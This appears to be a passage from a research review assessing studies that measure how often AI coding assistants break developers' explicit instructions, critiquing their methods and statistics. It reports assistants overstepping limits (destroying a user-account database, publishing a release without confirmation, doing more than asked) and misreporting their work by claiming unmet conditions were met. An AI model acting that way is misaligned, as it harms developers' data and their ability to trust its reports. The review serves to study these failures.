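Claude Opus 5's rate varied by no more than 14 points across the four wordings. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly matched it on the plain command but fell to 17.3% on the prohibition, which requires the same behavior. The two open-weight models stayed under 21% on all four wordings. The open-weight models ran only in qwen-code and the Claude models only in Claude Code, so the gap between the pairs could come from the models, the harnesses or both.

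The conditional wording did worse than both the prescriptive and the explanatory wordings in all three combinations where wording made a detectable difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to miss because the assistant must first recognize that the condition holds. That is plausible, but they tested only one sentence for each wording, and the sentences differ in length and word order as well as type, so the low score of one "if" sentence is weak evidence about conditional rules in general. The benefit of giving a reason is even less certain, since it helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no detectable difference for Opus 5.

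All-or-nothing scoring of sessions makes the differences look larger than scoring each function would. Suppose every session changes four functions and the assistant marks each one independently. Opus 5's 78.0% and 64.2% would then correspond to 94% and 90% of functions, a gap of about 4 points instead of 14. Sonnet 5's best and worst wordings would correspond to 92% and 64%, still a gap of about 28 points. The session rates also can't be compared directly with McMillan's rates, which count functions.

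The result is also limited because the 86 tasks come from only ten repositories. Tasks from one repository share code and a context file, so they provide less independent information than 86 unrelated tasks would, and Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values may be too optimistic. The rule is also artificial. It concerns a comment with no function in the program, which is easy to detect but which an assistant may easily dismiss as clutter. Skipping the tests or editing a forbidden file has consequences for the task, so an assistant may treat rules about such actions differently. The experiment gives some support for rewriting a conditional or prohibitive rule as a direct command when an assistant keeps breaking it, and then testing the new wording on the model in use.

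### Models since replaced

Developers can now use newer versions of almost all the models in these tests. OctoBench used Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Yang and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and McMillan used Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Tsuchida and colleagues tested Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in a November 2026 paper, but *sudo L7* (2026) already listed Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on its leaderboard that month. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers both newer models, as well as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. MiniMax-M3 has succeeded MiniMax-M2 and M2.1, which OctoBench also used.

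McMillan's attempt to include Opus 4.7 shows how hard it is to apply a rate measured on one model version to the next. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0% of functions with the reference file, well above Sonnet 4.6, but it needed a newer version of Claude Code that turned on a different thinking mode by default. It also answered 38 of 150 prompts with a clarifying question instead of code, and the rate excludes those sessions. McMillan rightly does not attribute the higher rate to the model alone.

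Newer models still pass individual checks far more often than they complete whole tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which has assistants build small games, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.6% of one basic group of checks and about 90–91% of the others, but met every requirement in only 24 of 47 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 26. The checks test what the finished game must do, so they don't measure how often assistants break standing rules, such as those in a context file.

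## Checking instructions against commits in real projects

In controlled tests, researchers choose the tasks and often the rules. They can study how assistants treat the rules developers write for their own projects by comparing a project's context file with the commits (saved sets of changes) that an assistant made while the file was in force. Public GitHub repositories contain both. It is hard to tell afterwards which rules applied to which commit, and whether the saved files show that the assistant followed them.

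In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked instructions against 6,541 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex in 268 repositories, and found a mean compliance rate of 59.8%. That implies a violation rate of about 40%, far above the 1% to 11% that OctoBench suggests for rules in context files. Some of the gap may be real, but measurement errors are large enough to explain much of it.

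### Which instructions a commit can test

The commits come from AIDev, a dataset of coding agents' pull requests on GitHub that Li, Zhang and Hassan present in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They identified each agent by the traces it leaves, such as a bot account, a branch name beginning with "copilot/" or "codex/", or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Voria and colleagues kept only the commits with the strongest signs of an agent's work. They then matched each commit to the version of the context file in force when the assistant made it, which gave them 621 distinct versions to analyse.

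They sorted the contents of these files by three criteria. An instruction is explicit if the file states it directly rather than implying it through an example. It is actionable if it describes something concrete that an assistant can do while changing software. It is observable if compliance can be checked from the files and other records in the commit, without knowing what the assistant ran or how it reasoned. The first two criteria are close to the definition of an explicit instruction used here. Observability only limits which instructions can be checked this way, since an assistant is equally bound by instructions that leave no trace in the commit.

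| Stage | Instructions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found in the files | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| With at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

"Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but it fails the third criterion. A linter is a program that scans code for style errors and common mistakes. If the committed code is clean, a reader can't tell whether the assistant ran the linter and fixed what it found, or wrote clean code and skipped the linter. An instruction that the code must pass the linter would be observable, because anyone can run the linter on the committed files. This criterion most affected instructions about building and running the software, which fell from 767 to 189.

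The researchers worked out the coding rules by hand on 15 files, and a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, then applied the criteria. One researcher checked its work on 84 files. The model missed only one instruction, and 96.3% of those it extracted were genuine, but it judged observability correctly only 85.0% of the time. Over 90% of the corrections to its observability and inclusion judgments changed a yes to a no. In the checked sample, 27.7% of genuine instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% of candidates in the full set. If the sample is representative, only about 4,000 instructions were really observable, rather than 6,552. Some of the rest probably dropped out later because no working script could be produced for them, but any that remained were checked against files that could not show whether the assistant had complied.

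### Writing and accepting the scripts

Each remaining instruction needed its own detector. Voria and colleagues considered writing one script per topic, but rules on the same topic often require different things. Among naming rules, for example, one project requires camelCase for method names and another requires snake_case for file names.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction and, separately, ten tests. Each test is a pair of made-up commits, one that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. For a camelCase rule, one commit might add a method called getUserName and the other might add get_user_name. Running every script on every pair gives 100 results per instruction.

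The method adapts *CodeT* (2022), which chooses among model-written programs by favouring those that pass model-written tests and agree with other candidates. Voria and colleagues found in a pilot that exact agreement almost never occurred with only ten scripts and ten tests, so they relaxed the requirement. An accepted script had to pass at least two of the ten pairs, and at least one other script had to overlap by 60% or more with the best script in the pairs it passed.

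Under these conditions, 4,123 of the 6,552 instructions (62.9%) got a script. For 1,006 of the others, no script passed any pair, and for 386 the best script passed only one. Another 997 had a script that passed enough pairs, but no second script agreed with it. The remaining 40 had too few working scripts to compare. Security rules were among the hardest to turn into scripts, with 48.5% getting one, compared with 75.6% of configuration rules.

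The two-pair minimum is lenient. If passing a pair requires judging both commits correctly, a script that answers at random would pass a given pair a quarter of the time and at least two of ten pairs about 76% of the time. The agreement requirement screens out many such scripts, since two scripts rarely make the same random errors. It is much less effective against a shared misreading, because one model wrote all the scripts and tests from the same description. All ten scripts agreed for 825 of the accepted instructions, but 589 were accepted with only the minimum of two in agreement.

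### When there is nothing to check

A script that works on its test pairs can still give a meaningless answer on a real commit. A typical script for a Python naming rule looks for badly named methods and reports compliance if it finds none. If a commit changes only a configuration file, the script finds no methods and reports compliance. Voria and colleagues found that 62.3% of the accepted scripts (2,569) report compliance on a commit that touches no relevant files.

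Vacuous compliance of this kind can greatly inflate the measured compliance rate. In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 commits, ten of which touch Python files, and breaks the naming rule in five of those ten. Its compliance rate is 50%, but a script that also passes the other 90 commits would report 95%. Before running the script, researchers therefore need to decide which commits give the assistant an opportunity to follow or break the rule.

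Voria and colleagues used the test pairs to decide which commits each accepted script should check. They collected the types of file that appeared in the script's tests, such as files ending in .py or files with a fixed name such as Dockerfile, and ran the script only on commits that touched at least one file of those types. Rules about commit messages or branch names applied to every commit.

Half of the accepted scripts (2,070) had no commits to which they applied. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts, each on one instruction and one commit. Configuration rules were easy to turn into scripts, but only 36.8% of those scripts had an applicable commit because developers seldom change configuration files.

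The filter is still coarse. If the tests for a rule on database migrations contain Python files, the filter treats the rule as applicable to any commit that touches Python, even if the commit involves no migration. A better detector would look for what the rule governs before reporting compliance or a violation, and would return a third answer, "not applicable", if it didn't find it.

### What the scripts reported

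For each instruction, Voria and colleagues calculated the share of applicable commits that complied. The mean share was 59.8% and the median was 100%. Assistants always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in some applicable commits.

Small samples explain some of this split, but not most of it. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had only one, which forces the result to 0% or 100%. If assistants followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently in each commit, an instruction with five commits would come out at 0% or 100% about 9% of the time. But among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% came out at 0% or 100%.

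Voria and colleagues conclude that assistants tend to follow a given instruction either almost always or almost never. That may be true, but their data would look much the same if many of the scripts used to check compliance were wrong. A faulty script tends to make the same error every time it runs, so the instruction it checks also ends up at 0% or 100%. Requiring more commits per instruction removes flukes but not this kind of error. The commits are also not independent, because several may change the same file, and a script that flags something in that file will flag it each time.

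The rates also differed between assistants:

| Assistant | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% | 100% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Codex | 117 | 51.2% | 100% |

Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained statistically significant when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with fewer than three commits, and when they excluded those with fewer than five. The difference is small. If one instruction is picked at random from each group, the Copilot instruction is more likely than the Claude Code instruction to have the higher rate, by 12 to 15 percentage points. Copilot's lead over Codex was significant only in the full data, and Claude Code and Codex did not differ significantly.

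The surviving gap is weak evidence that Copilot follows instructions better. Voria and colleagues did not adjust for the kinds of rules each assistant faced, and they treat the gap as an association. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that only 8.3% of AIDev's more popular repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the dataset's five agents, so a comparison of Copilot with Claude Code is also largely a comparison of different projects with different context files.

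The way AIDev identifies commits can also make violations look more common than they are. Some projects forbid crediting an AI in commit messages, and Claude Code's work is often recognizable only by that credit. If Claude Code obeys such a rule, its commits are likely to be missing from the data, while those that break the rule remain. The measured compliance rate for that rule would then be close to zero, however often Claude Code obeyed it. This probably affects few instructions, but it affects Claude Code more than Copilot, which acts through its own bot account.

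Only one difference between instruction types held up in every check. Assistants followed rules on implementation details, such as code conventions, more often than rules on testing (63.6% against 49.2%). Rules on the development process had a mean compliance rate of only 34.0%, but this lower rate was no longer significant once instructions with fewer than three commits were excluded, which left just 14 process rules.

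### How much could be detector error

One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and compared each with its instruction. Only 67 (71.3%) implemented the instruction correctly. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80%.

The most common fault was a hard-coded example. If a context file says to give service classes descriptive names, "for example PaymentService", a faulty script might require a class called PaymentService in every commit and record a violation for every correctly named class with a different name. This example is invented, but Voria and colleagues found scripts that had turned sample filenames, type names and argument values into requirements. A script like this would usually place its instruction in the never-followed group.

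*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) warns of a related problem in model-written checks. A model that can see the tests may hard-code the test cases instead of implementing the rule. Voria and colleagues avoided this by generating scripts and tests separately, but their model could still copy an example from the instruction.

The spot check allows a rough estimate of how much faulty scripts could have affected the headline result. If 28.7% of the 2,053 scripts used on real commits were faulty, as in the sample, there would be about 590 faulty scripts. If all of them had reported no compliance, removing them would cut the never-followed group from 766 instructions to about 176, or 12% of those that remain, and raise mean compliance to about 84%. If they had all reported full compliance, removing them would raise the never-followed share to 52% and lower the mean to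 about 44%.

Neither extreme is likely. Hard-coded examples suggest that the true figure is above 59.8%, but the spot check doesn't record what verdicts the faulty scripts gave on real commits, so we can't tell how far above. We also can't apply the usual correction for detector error, which requires the share of compliant cases wrongly flagged and the share of violations found. Someone would have to judge a sample of the 18,594 verdicts by hand to get those numbers. The never-followed group would be the most useful place to start, because a single faulty script there can account for a whole series of violations.

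### Biases in both directions

Voria and colleagues call their violation rate a lower bound, but it may be too high. They argue that irrelevant commits that slip past the filter can only make compliance look higher, which is true only for the 62.3% of scripts that report compliance when there is nothing to check. Because scripts can return only yes or no, the other 37.7% presumably record a violation unless they crash. For example, a script for "add a test for every new endpoint" might fail any commit without a test file, including one that adds no endpoint. Voria and colleagues also found that hard-coded examples make scripts too strict, which would raise the violation rate further.

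Judging whole files can also overstate how often assistants break instructions. The scripts received the full contents of each changed file before and after the commit, but no list of the changed lines. Many rules cover only what the assistant adds or modifies. If a file already contained 20 badly named methods and the assistant fixed an unrelated line, a script that checked only the finished file could count all 20 as the assistant's violations. A script could also miss something the assistant left out because compliant code already in the file satisfied the check.

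*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) suggests that old violations are common. It examined architectural rules, which restrict how parts of a program import code from each other. In 26 of 33 confirmed violations, all of the offending imports predated the project's context file. An assistant that later edited those files would have inherited the violations.

The same study also counted new violations and found very few. Among 7,480 commits made in 96 projects after the rules were written, an automated checker flagged 30 (0.4%) as adding a forbidden import. Human reviewers confirmed 14 of the 30. Commits made with an agent's help had 2.9 confirmed violations per 1,000, compared with 1.6 for other commits, a difference that could be due to chance.

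In Voria and colleagues' data, by contrast, mean compliance with architectural instructions was only 38.2%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Voria and colleagues covered a wider range of architectural rules and averaged over only 40 instructions, while many of the 7,480 commits probably added no import that could have broken a rule. Even so, a method that counts only new violations and has people confirm them gives very different results from one that uses scripts to check whole files. The reviewers here rejected more than half of the flags, so a count based on flags alone would have been more than twice the confirmed count.

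Splitting work into commits can also create apparent violations. The median commit in Voria and colleagues' data changed a single file. An assistant told to add tests with every new feature might commit the feature first and the tests a minute later. A script that checks each commit separately would mark the first as a violation, even though the pull request as a whole complies. This may partly explain why testing rules scored lower than rules on code conventions. For rules that call for changes to several files, the pull request is usually a better unit to check.

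Other errors make assistants look better. A commit that satisfies a rule counts as compliant even if the assistant ignored the rule or would have done the same without it. This is correct for a violation rate, which measures only how often assistants break instructions. But it means the 59.8% figure doesn't measure how much the instructions changed the assistants' behavior, since many projects require conventions that assistants already follow by default.

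Even with perfect scripts, the figure would not be a general compliance rate. The 2,053 instructions are a non-random subset, less than a quarter, of the explicit and actionable ones. The subset includes only instructions that leave traces in files, that a small model could turn into a script, and that concern files the assistant happened to change. The figure also averages over instructions, so it doesn't show how likely an assistant is to comply on a typical occasion when an instruction applies.

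The study covers only public projects, and its assistants are out of date. AIDev's first release stops at 22 June 2025, and its fourth runs only to November 2025, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026). A team would therefore find the study's method more useful than its estimate of how often assistants break instructions. If the team checked the scripts and used a stricter test of whether a rule applies to a commit, it could find out which of its own rules its assistant never follows.

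### What never reaches a commit

Many of the rules developers write are about process. Zarzycki found rules on workflow in 85.4% of the repositories with context files, rules on the assistant's own behavior in 79.3%, and rules on the code and related files in 88.7%. Researchers can check the results of some workflow rules in a commit, such as the format of its message, but they can't tell from it whether the assistant asked before installing a package, read the design notes first, or ran the tests before declaring the work done.

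Checking these rules requires a record of the session. Yang and colleagues could tell when an assistant had skipped the required checks because they had the record of each run. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, a 2026 benchmark of 500 tasks, similarly examines what the assistant does along the way as well as the pull request it produces. Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026) also turns context-file rules into scripts, but some of these intercept commands as the assistant issues them, so they can catch a forbidden command that leaves no trace in the files.

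AIDev also has no record of the chat between the developer and the assistant, so a study based on it can't count violations of instructions given there. Some of the violations it does count are doubtful, because the developer may have waived a rule in the context file during the chat.

A commit also doesn't record which files the harness loaded. Zarzycki dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026. Before then, Claude Code could have broken a rule in AGENTS.md without having received it, unless the project's CLAUDE.md pointed to that file. A study that pairs commits with context files has to confirm that the assistant read that kind of file when the commit was made.

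Finally, developers correct or throw away some of the assistant's work before they commit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) linked records of real coding sessions to the commits that followed and found that 59.4% of the code the assistants produced survived into a commit. Developers chose not to commit most of the rest. Much of the discarded code may have broken no instruction. But if a developer notices that the assistant has edited a forbidden file and undoes the edit before committing, the violation never appears in the project's history. Commits are therefore better evidence of the violations that developers missed or accepted than of all violations by assistants.

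## What developers' session logs show

Session logs record much of what commits leave out, including the developer's messages and the assistant's replies. Depending on the tool that saved them, they may also include the assistant's commands and file edits. Some developers publish their logs with their code, so researchers can look for places where a developer objected to what the assistant did.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and found 16,118 breakdowns. In 38.33% of these, the assistant had broken an explicit constraint. This percentage is a share of breakdowns, so it describes what developers complain about rather than how often assistants violate constraints. A rough calculation from the study's other numbers suggests 2.5 to 4.3 visible violations per 100 developer messages.

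### Finding breakdowns in the logs

Of these sessions, 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files in the project folder. They date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat, the dataset that Baumann and colleagues built. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and about 8,350 at the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

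Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown in which the assistant departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer then corrects it or objects in the chat. The study therefore misses cases where the developer fixes the code without mentioning the problem in the chat.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for breakdowns. It read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. The researchers kept the developer's messages in full but cut the middle out of long assistant turns, leaving 5,000 characters in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. For each breakdown, GPT-5.4 wrote a description, quoted the supporting messages and rated its confidence.

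To check whether the cuts affected the results, the researchers searched 30 sessions again without them. Of all the breakdowns found in either search, 81.8% appeared in both. The researchers conclude that the cuts rarely add or remove a breakdown. That is a generous reading, since nearly a fifth of the breakdowns appeared in only one search, though some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

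### What the second pass rejected

The search produced 29,896 records. Tang and colleagues read 100 of them and found that GPT-5.4 had often reported breakdowns that the quoted messages did not support, even though they had instructed it to prefer precision. They therefore added a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 judged each record on its quotations alone. It kept 16,118 records (53.9%) and gave a reason for each one it rejected.

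| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected records |
|---|---|
| **The model applied its own norms** | **42.28%** |
| Claims the assistant misread the developer's intent, but the developer never objected | 19.60% |
| Criticizes an unrequested action the developer accepted | 14.97% |
| Criticizes the assistant's working style, but the developer never objected | 4.25% |
| Description contradicts the quoted messages | 3.46% |
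| **The log hid what happened** | **57.72%** |
| Assistant may have acted outside the visible chat | 35.68% |
| Session ended before the assistant could finish | 12.96% |
| Claim depends on project files or facts not shown | 8.70% |
| Model mistook a cut in the text for real behavior | 0.38% |

The first group consists mostly of cases where the model applied its own standard of good conduct. For example, it might flag an assistant for editing a file without asking first, when the developer had shown no sign of minding. A detector that does this measures departures from that standard, and most of those departures break no instruction.

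The second group is harder to interpret, because a rejected claim may still be true. If the developer asks the assistant to run the tests and the chat shows no test run, the assistant may have skipped them or run them in a part of the session missing from the log. The filter rejects the claim that it skipped them unless the developer complains. This is the right choice for precision, but it removes some real violations, especially omissions. About 4,900 records fell into this category alone.

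The researchers also tested whether the filter was too strict by removing the eight rejection categories from its instructions, leaving only the general criterion. The share of records kept rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. They then read 30 of the newly kept records and found that 27 described breakdowns that had not occurred.

The written categories therefore did most of the useful filtering. Two annotators checked 200 records that passed the full filter and estimated its precision at 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96). If that figure also holds for the records both versions kept, and a tenth of the newly kept ones are genuine, precision under the looser instructions would be about 0.72. This estimate is calculated from the published figures, and 30 records is a small sample.

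It is less clear how many breakdowns the method misses. Two annotators read 30 sessions and rated the method's coverage of each from 0 to 2, where 2 means that it found every valid breakdown. The mean rating was 1.77. This suggests good coverage, but a rating of 1 could mean that the method missed one breakdown in ten or half of them, so the mean can't be converted into the share of breakdowns found. The ratings also cover only breakdowns that drew an objection.

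A model that both finds and checks breakdowns could make the same errors in both steps. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the whole procedure on 500 sessions and got 362 valid breakdowns, compared with 340 from GPT-5.4. The similar totals are reassuring, but the two models may not have found the same breakdowns.

### What the labels cover

Tang and colleagues read records to identify seven kinds of breakdown, revising the categories over three rounds. GPT-5.4 then labelled every record. About 30% received more than one label, so the shares for the seven kinds add up to more than 100%.

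| What the assistant did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
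| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The first label is close to this report's definition of a violation. It applies when the assistant did not follow an instruction, including a prohibition or a required step, that the developer "stated literally and visibly". Some cases are minor, such as an assistant that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop. Others concern the work itself, as when a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column and the assistant turned it into a full migration workflow.

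GPT-5.4 did not always apply the label as written. In the example the researchers chose to represent constraint violations, a developer wanted help with passwordless login. The assistant changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the database of user accounts and destroyed its data, then prepared changes that would have deleted it again. According to the record's description, the assistant should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible, so it was not an explicit instruction. The second attempt comes closer to a violation because the developer had by then objected furiously, but the quoted messages contain no earlier order to leave the accounts alone.

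In a sample of 100 records, GPT-5.4's labels for the kind of breakdown exactly matched the human experts' labels in 84%, while two experts working separately matched each other in 79%. These figures cover all seven kinds of breakdown together, so the error rate for constraint violations alone could be higher or lower.

The label also captures few violations of rules in context files. The method compares the assistant's work with the developer's messages, and the second pass rejects claims that depend on files it can't access. A broken rule in CLAUDE.md therefore counts only if the developer mentions it in the chat, so the study mostly measures violations of instructions typed in the chat.

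In about 1,000 breakdowns, the assistant broke a constraint and also misreported its work, typically by claiming to have met a condition that it had not. These made up 27.56% of the cases where it misreported its work. A developer who relies on the assistant's closing summary would miss these violations.

The researchers also labelled causes, but the labels explain little about constraint violations. They attributed 73.68% of these violations to "instruction-following failure", a label they used when the instruction was clear and no more specific cause was visible. They attributed 4.91% to a default habit that overrode the instruction, such as adding checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal.

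### Shares of breakdowns and rates per message

Constraint violations make up a larger share of breakdowns at the command line than in editors, and Tang and colleagues describe command-line sessions as "more prone to constraint violations". The shares do not establish this, because breakdowns of all kinds were much rarer per message at the command line. The study found 0.051 breakdowns per user turn there, against 0.132 in editors. A user turn is one message from the developer. Multiplying each rate by the share of constraint violations gives

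command line: 0.051 × 0.4949 ≈ 0.025

editor: 0.132 × 0.3226 ≈ 0.043

The researchers do not report these products, which are calculated from the published averages. The products reverse the order, with visible constraint violations about 1.7 times as common per message in editors.

Counting constraint violations per session puts the two settings back in their original order. The position of the overall share, 38.33%, between the shares for the two settings implies that about 35% of all breakdowns came from the command line. This makes it possible to estimate the number of constraint violations in each setting and divide it by the number of sessions.

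| Measure of constraint violations | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breakdowns | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Per 100 user turns (arithmetic) | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Per 100 sessions (arithmetic) | 28 | 34 |

Command-line sessions have more violations per session because they are longer. The median command-line session has five user turns, compared with three in editors, and the longest 5% of command-line sessions have at least 59 turns.

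None of these is a rate per opportunity to break a rule. No rule may apply to a message such as "continue", while a request for a whole feature may start an hour of work in which dozens apply. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks at the command line, so each message there probably creates more opportunities. They may also watch that work less closely and object to a smaller share of the violations.

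The two settings also differ in assistants and tasks. Claude Code produced about 80% of the command-line sessions, while most editor logs do not record which assistant the developer used. With only SpecStory sessions included, the command-line share of constraint violations fell from 49.49% to 44.75%. The settings still differ, but some of the gap comes from combining two datasets.

Trends over time can also be misread if a share is mistaken for a rate. Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per user turn fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved a broken constraint rose. This can happen even if violations become rarer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 messages in the first year lead to 100 breakdowns, 30 of which are constraint violations. In the second year, 1,000 messages lead to 50 breakdowns, 20 of which are constraint violations. The share rises from 30% to 40%, but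 violations fall from 3 to 2 per 100 messages.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code, which tests can measure, more than following the developer's rules. This would explain a rising share. They found the rise separately in editors and at the command line. But they report no trend in constraint violations per message, so the study doesn't show that assistants have become worse at following instructions.

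The overall decline is also hard to interpret. The fitted line falls by 0.000264 breakdowns per user turn each day, or about 0.12 over the whole period, which is nearly as much as the average rate in editors. Some of the fall comes from the changing mix of sessions, because command-line sessions have fewer breakdowns per turn and are concentrated in the later months. But the two averages differ by only about 0.08, so even a complete switch from editors to the command line would not account for the whole fall. The rest could come from better models, or from changes in who publishes logs or how readily they complain.

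### Damage and recovery

Tang and colleagues classify 90.50% of breakdowns as causing no damage beyond the developer's lost time and patience, 8.44% as causing damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 breakdowns, or 0.07%, as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the assistant crossed a limit that the developer had set explicitly, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. Breakdowns in this group were more likely than the others to involve a broken instruction.

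The damage classification is the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on severity in 64% of the sample. In the test with Claude Opus 4.8, damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% of breakdowns, which supports calling it rare, but there could be many more than 11 cases.

Damage spread beyond the code the assistant was working on more often at the command line than in editors. When there was any damage, it affected other parts of the project in 31.03% of command-line cases and 12.70% of editor cases. It reached external systems, such as deployed websites, in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases.

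Only 9.33% of breakdowns in the logs ended in a successful repair. In 91.49% of these repairs, the assistant fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The researchers take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be right, but a breakdown enters the data only if the developer objects, so the method almost guarantees such a result. If an assistant edits a forbidden file and restores it before the developer reads the reply, the data would normally not include that breakdown.

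### Pushback in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues measured pushback more broadly, by classifying individual messages. Their sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves session logs to a separate branch of the project. The first release of the dataset, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 developer messages and 2 million tool calls (the assistant's individual commands, searches and file edits).

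A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, used each message and the conversation before it to label the message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something did not work, or no pushback. Tang and colleagues quote a pushback rate of 41% of turns, from the first release. In the September release, the rate for Claude Code sessions is 45.7%, or 50.2% including turns that the developer interrupted.

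Nearly half of all turns are labelled as pushback, but in some of these the assistant broke no instruction. The labelling instructions count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the developer has simply changed the instruction. They also count a message reporting that a page now returns an error, whether or not the error contradicts anything the developer asked for. When in doubt, the labelling model tends to choose pushback if the message contains words such as "undo", "broken" or "wrong".

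Changes of mind probably account for a minority of pushback. Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by the developer's style. They classed the developer as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the assistant wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. The most common style was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. But each label describes only the main pattern of a session, so developers with other labels can also sometimes drop a requirement. And a precise correction often adds a detail the developer had not mentioned, which doesn't mean the assistant broke an instruction either.

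The labels are also unreliable. On 100 messages labelled by people, Qwen 3.5 9B correctly judged whether there was pushback in 79% and chose the right category in 67%. Two human annotators working separately agreed on whether there was pushback in 94.4% of 90 messages, so people can make the distinction fairly consistently. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, but the researchers chose the smaller model because it was much cheaper to run on full transcripts.

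Pushback also varies with the type of work. It reached 74% of messages about the visual design of user interfaces, where developers often can't tell what they want until they see a version. An assistant used mainly for such work would appear less obedient than one used mainly for routine maintenance, even if both broke instructions equally often.

Interruptions have the same weakness. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the assistant's last step was submitting a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many developers evidently stop the assistant when they see its plan, before it has changed any code. A plan can contradict an instruction, but rejecting one is often just part of deciding what to build.

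Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 breakdowns per user turn in command-line sessions, about an eighth of the 41% pushback figure, even though about 70% of those sessions come from the first release of SWE-chat. One breakdown can include several messages of pushback, which explains some of the gap. Tang and colleagues also required quoted evidence that something had materially impeded the developer. Visible constraint violations were rarer still, at roughly 0.025 per turn. Most pushback under the broad definition therefore seems to concern something other than a broken explicit instruction.

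### Violations that draw no objection

Counting pushback also misses violations that the developer fixes without comment or that nobody notices. Silent fixes may be common, since developers in SWE-chat deleted 29.8% of assistant-written code before committing, and a developer can delete or undo a change without sending the assistant a message.

Some evidence on unnoticed failures comes from general chat. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models flagged some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and the failure was entirely visible in only 12%.

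The 79% figure is a poor guide to coding sessions. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not object later. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Most coding sessions have several turns, and a failing program is easier to notice than a wrong fact. Purely as an illustration, if half of all constraint violations drew no objection, the true rates would be twice the visible ones, or about 5 per 100 messages at the command line and 9 in editors.

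Developers probably object to some violations more often than others. Tang and colleagues note that people tend to complain about broken constraints but may fix a small coding error themselves. If so, constraint violations make up less than 38.33% of all breakdowns, including those developers don't mention. Among constraint violations, a developer will notice an assistant that keeps asking unwanted questions sooner than one that skipped reading the design notes.

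How often people object also depends on how skilled they are at using AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Because 59% of the failures were visible in the first group and 12% in the second, visible failures appeared in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. Counting objections would therefore make the assistant seem to fail about thirteen times as often with the most skilled users, although their measured failure rate was less than three times as high.

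Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, which may explain why they had more failures. The ratings depended partly on whether a user questioned and refined the answers, so some link between skill and visible failure is built in. Even so, the finding calls for caution when comparing two products or two periods by pushback. A product that attracts more demanding developers, or an interface that makes changes easier to inspect, can raise pushback even if the assistant breaks instructions no more often.

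### Whose sessions these are

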